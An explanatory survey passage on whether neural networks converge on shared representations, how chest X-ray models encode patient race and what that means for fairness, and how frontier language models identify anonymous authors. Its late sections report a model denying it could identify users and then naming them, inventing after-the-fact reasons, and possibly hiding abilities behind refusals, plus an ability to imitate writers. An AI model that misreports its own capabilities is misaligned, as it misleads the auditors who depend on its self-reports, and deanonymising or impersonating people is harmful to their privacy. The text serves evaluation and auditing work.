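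Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle, that networks converge on which things are neighbours. The correction removes similarity that arises by chance, but not similarity with an uninteresting cause. In the microscopy study, trained and untrained networks ranked gene pairs alike because the same simple cues affected both, and shuffling the images would not have revealed this. Such cues are less likely to link a photograph to its caption, and agreement that grows with a model's ability suggests that learning is involved. Still, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models' abilities are unlikely to explain all the agreement, because activations also depend on the data researchers use for the comparison.

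### Shared links without shared distances

Unlike whole-space similarity, nearest-neighbour agreement covers only nearby items and ignores the exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) investigates which of these two differences explains Gröger and colleagues' result.

They needed a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. For each network, they linked all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then calculated the share of links that two networks' trees had in common. In the five-item example, both trees consist of the links dog–wolf, wolf–car, car–lorry and lorry–banana, so they overlap completely, even though the wolf–car link is 9 long in one network and 1.5 in the other.

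On the same 204 pairs of models, the overlap between trees generally grew with the models' size, even after the shuffling correction. You and colleagues then gave less credit to links with different lengths in the two networks. If d₁ and d₂ are the lengths after adjusting for each network's overall scale, a shared link counts for

exp(−|ln d₁ − ln d₂| / τ),

where a smaller τ is stricter. If one length is twice the other, the link counts for half at τ = 1 and for about a thousandth at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.1, average agreement fell to 39% of its original value for nearest neighbours and to 35% for trees. The fall itself is unsurprising, since the formula can only reduce the score. More informatively, the increase with model size also became weaker, both for neighbours and for trees.

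You et al. conclude that networks converge on which things belong together across the whole collection, but much less on how far apart they are. The weaker agreement on distance is well supported. The evidence for agreement beyond local neighbourhoods is less independent than it seems, because this kind of tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Those links make up at least half of the tree, and three of the four links in the five-item example. This may be one reason the two scores had a correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs.

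### What shared neighbourhoods would allow

Shared neighbourhoods would support transfer that relies on which items are close. If researchers had labelled the dog as an animal and the car as a vehicle, they could give the wolf the dog's label and the lorry the car's in either network of the example, because the dog and wolf are nearest neighbours, as are the car and lorry. Searching for related items would also work. A text collection could help to organise pictures in this way if enough pictures already had captions to link the two.

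A rule based on position would not carry over from one network to the other. In the image network, a cut-off at 5 separates the two animals from everything else. In the language network, the same cut-off would group the car and the lorry with the animals. Linear probes have this problem, and so do alarms that go off when an input is unusually far from familiar ones. To use one network's activations in another, researchers generally have to train a connection between them, as Han and colleagues did with a million captioned images.

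These comparisons also treat each picture as a single item. Two networks could both place a photograph of a kitchen near other kitchens even if only one encoded the distance to the sink. Shared neighbourhoods therefore give little reason to expect depth or outlines to transfer from text.

A more direct test is *model stitching*, which feeds the activations of one network into the later layers of another and measures how well the combined network performs. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes it as a rigorous test of whether two networks' activations are interchangeable. Agreement between features cannot replace such a test. In Yosinski and colleagues' control, later layers trained on top of exact copies of the original network's early layers did not always recover the original accuracy.

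## Unintended sensitivity to who a person is

Features that carry over to unplanned tasks are sometimes unwelcome. A hospital that uses a network to detect disease may not want the network's activations to reveal a patient's race, and people who write anonymously may not want a chatbot to be able to name them.

### Race in medical images

Neural networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists generally assume nobody can do. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks for this task on three large collections of chest X-rays. One standard architecture reached an AUROC of 0.97–0.99 on new images from the collection it was trained on and 0.91–0.98 on images from the other two.

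This sensitivity came from training on race labels, so it is not emergent. But the result shows that X-rays contain information about race, which means a network trained only to detect disease could pick it up too.

The obvious explanations did not account for it. Predictions of race from body-mass index had an AUROC of 0.55, and predictions from age, sex, disease and build together reached only 0.65. In most cases, networks predicted race nearly as well from one ninth of an X-ray as from the whole. They even did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues never found out which features of the images reveal race.

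### What a disease model's activations contain

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect 14 conditions. They then froze the weights and replaced the last layer with a new one that predicted race, which amounts to a linear probe. For comparison, they did the same with a network trained on everyday photographs and one with random weights. The table gives the AUROC for telling each racial group from the others.

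| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained without X-rays revealed race about as well as the disease models did. General image features were therefore enough, and learning to detect disease added little or nothing specific to race. A network trained to predict disease, race and sex had an average AUROC for race about 0.17 higher than the disease models, so they revealed much less about race than they could have.

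### Does the information affect the diagnosis?

Glocker and colleagues also compared the models' errors across racial groups, because a probe's success does not show that race affects the diagnosis. Among patients with an abnormality, one model wrongly labelled 23% of Black patients and 20% of White patients as having none. But the Black patients in the test were younger on average, and disease was not equally common in the two groups. When the researchers resampled the test images to even out these differences, the error rate was 20% for both groups.

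After resampling, the model still detected fluid around the lungs less often in Black patients (72% of cases) than in White patients (78%). The researchers found no strong evidence that the model used race, although some statistical tests linked race to the score for this condition. They suggest other possible causes, such as fewer training images from Black patients or training labels that repeat doctors' misdiagnoses.

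*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,456 networks trained in different ways to detect different diseases. The more a network's activations revealed about a patient's group, the more its error rates tended to differ between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks that recognised images without abnormalities, and 0.71 for race in networks that detected fluid around the lungs.

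Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic information as a shortcut, but the correlations alone do not establish this. Older people are more often ill, for example, so activations that track disease will also track age.

Experiments that change the training give somewhat stronger evidence. One method penalises a network if a second network can identify a patient's group from its activations. Another adjusts how much each group counts in training. Under ordinary training, the rates of missed cases of an enlarged heart in the oldest and youngest adults differed by 20 percentage points. Both methods could close this gap with little loss of overall performance. But the second method does not directly remove demographic information, so its success does not show that the information caused the gap. A more direct test would be to remove the race direction from a finished model's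 activations and check whether its diagnoses change, but neither group of researchers did this.

### Fairness in a new hospital

Yang and colleagues found that networks that were accurate on images like their training data were usually accurate on images from other hospitals too, but fairness carried over less reliably. In 5 of the 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute they tested, networks with smaller gaps between groups on familiar data tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. One network was about equally likely to miss illness in men and women in its original setting, but at a new hospital its error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

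Averaged over 42 tests, choosing the networks whose activations revealed least about patients' groups led to smaller gaps in new hospitals than choosing the networks that had seemed fairest at the start. Gichoya and colleagues had doubted that developers could remove racial information from medical images, because it seemed to be everywhere in them. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that reducing it can help even if some remains. *Drop the shortcuts* similarly reports that training on altered copies of the images makes race harder to detect and improves fairness.

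Removing the information has drawbacks, however. Sex is a risk factor for breast cancer, so a network that ignored it could be less accurate. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, networks with more equal error rates across groups gave probability estimates whose reliability varied more between groups.

An auditor can't tell from the list of 14 conditions that a disease model can output whether its activations also encode patients' race or sex. Testing only whether race can be decoded would flag almost any network, including one with random weights. Comparing error rates between groups is more informative, and auditors need to repeat this comparison wherever a hospital plans to use the network. The comparison requires data on patients' race, which Gichoya and colleagues recommend including in imaging datasets. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*,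 studies often leave out results for subgroups, and few test a system at several outside sites.

### Naming the author of an unpublished text

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had named her as the most likely author of 125 words from an unpublished draft. ChatGPT and Gemini named other writers. To make sure that Claude was not using information from her account, Piper ran the test in a private mode with no stored memory and again through the developer interface. A friend also ran it on his own computer, and Claude named Piper each time.

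The draft was about political television, a likely subject for a political columnist, so the topic may have narrowed the range of possible authors. Piper therefore tried a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, and Opus 4.7 named her every time. It also identified her from her fantasy novel, but needed about 500 words. ChatGPT named her from the review and the essay.

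Other journalists got similar results. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers replicated the finding with a passage from his 2019 book, though this is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the training data. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who used her own unpublished writing. Claude needed 1,132 words from one chapter of a novel to identify her.

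The model failed to identify Piper's friends from their writing when they had published little under their own names, but its wrong answers were sometimes close. Given messages that one friend had written in a group chat, it named two other members of the group, one of them Piper. She suggests that friends pick up each other's writing habits.

### Denials and objections

Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, found that Opus 4.7 reliably recognised his writing, although he considers himself a very minor figure online. When he asked in a separate conversation what it knew about him, it answered that it knew nothing. That answer may have been accurate, since the model had no sample of his writing in that conversation. But some users reported that the model insisted it couldn't identify them from their writing and then named them.

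The model's explanations were unreliable too. It told Piper that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed, which she doubts. She thinks the model makes up such reasons after reaching an answer.

One reader of Piper's article objected that she is known for asking AI models to guess authors, so a model might name her whenever someone asks it who wrote a text. That could also explain why her name came up for her friend's messages, but not why the model recognised other people. Another reader first got wrong names, which he traced to a list of favourite writers in his account settings. After he deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper. Some users thought the model relied more on topic than on style.

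A more basic problem is that these were informal tests on a few texts, and people whom the model named had more reason to write about the result. The tests don't show how often the model names the wrong person.

### Error rates

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) systematically measured error rates in newer models, though they did not test Opus 4.7 on naming people. They gave each model a single text, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked who had written it.

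The largest set contained 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020, written by 3,342 people. The conference had never published the reviews or revealed who wrote them. The other texts in the table date from September and October 2026, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them.

| Model | Unpublished reviews | Research papers (any co-author) | Stories and novel excerpts | Reddit comments (username) |
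|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5% | 46.2% | 32.0% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% | 34.7% | 19.9% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% | 31.7% | 18.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 5.2% |

As Piper's tests had suggested, success depended on how much a person had published. Fable 5.2 identified 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of those by people with no other activity there.

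The models were often wrong, but their stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of at least 25%. It was wrong with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 5.1% for the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Even so, an employer who trusted every answer given with at least 25% confidence would blame the wrong person about one time in eight.

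Both content and style helped identify the writer. Given the full text of 34 recent papers, Opus 5.5 named a co-author for 76% of them. It named one for 53% when given only the title and abstract and asked who works on the problem, and for 12% when given only five keywords. Reviewers who cited their own papers were also much easier to identify.

To test the role of style, Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite texts in a less recognisable style while keeping the content. Accuracy on a smaller set of private reviews fell from about 41% to 15%. Opus 5.5's accuracy on papers fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, so the content of the papers was nearly enough to reach the original accuracy.

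This ability probably does not go beyond what training rewarded. Web pages often show an author's name beside the text, so a model that links the two can predict the name better. Recognising the author also helps the model predict what that person will write next. As with translation, the training text can contain many relevant examples even if nobody set out to teach the ability. Desai and colleagues studied only the models' outputs, so their results do not show which features in the activations represent an author's identity.

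### Testing instead of asking

A refusal or denial is weak evidence that a model lacks this ability. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they used the developer interface. For accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as slightly familiar, its accuracy also rose with more reasoning, from 8% at the lowest setting tested to 38% at the highest.

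Some users found that Opus 4.8, the version after 4.7, refused more often and was wrong when it did guess. Those results cannot show whether the ability had weakened or the model had only stopped displaying it, since a model can have abilities that ordinary prompts do not elicit.

Some self-reports are useful, though. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and asked how familiar it was with that person. Its ratings predicted which accounts it could identify better than posting frequency did (AUROC 0.89 versus 0.78). The researchers could trust these ratings because they had checked them against texts whose authors they knew. An auditor also needs such texts, including some by people with little public writing, to measure how often a model names someone who didn't write the text.

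Testing whether a model can recognise writers can still miss its ability to imitate them. Desai and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 usernames and asked it to write two comments in each person's style. The model had rated 166 of the accounts as familiar and identified them from real comments. For 74 of these, it then attributed at least one of its two imitations to the person it had imitated. Only the model judged the imitations, so they might not fool a human reader, but the result suggests that a model that can recognise a writer may also be able to impersonate them.
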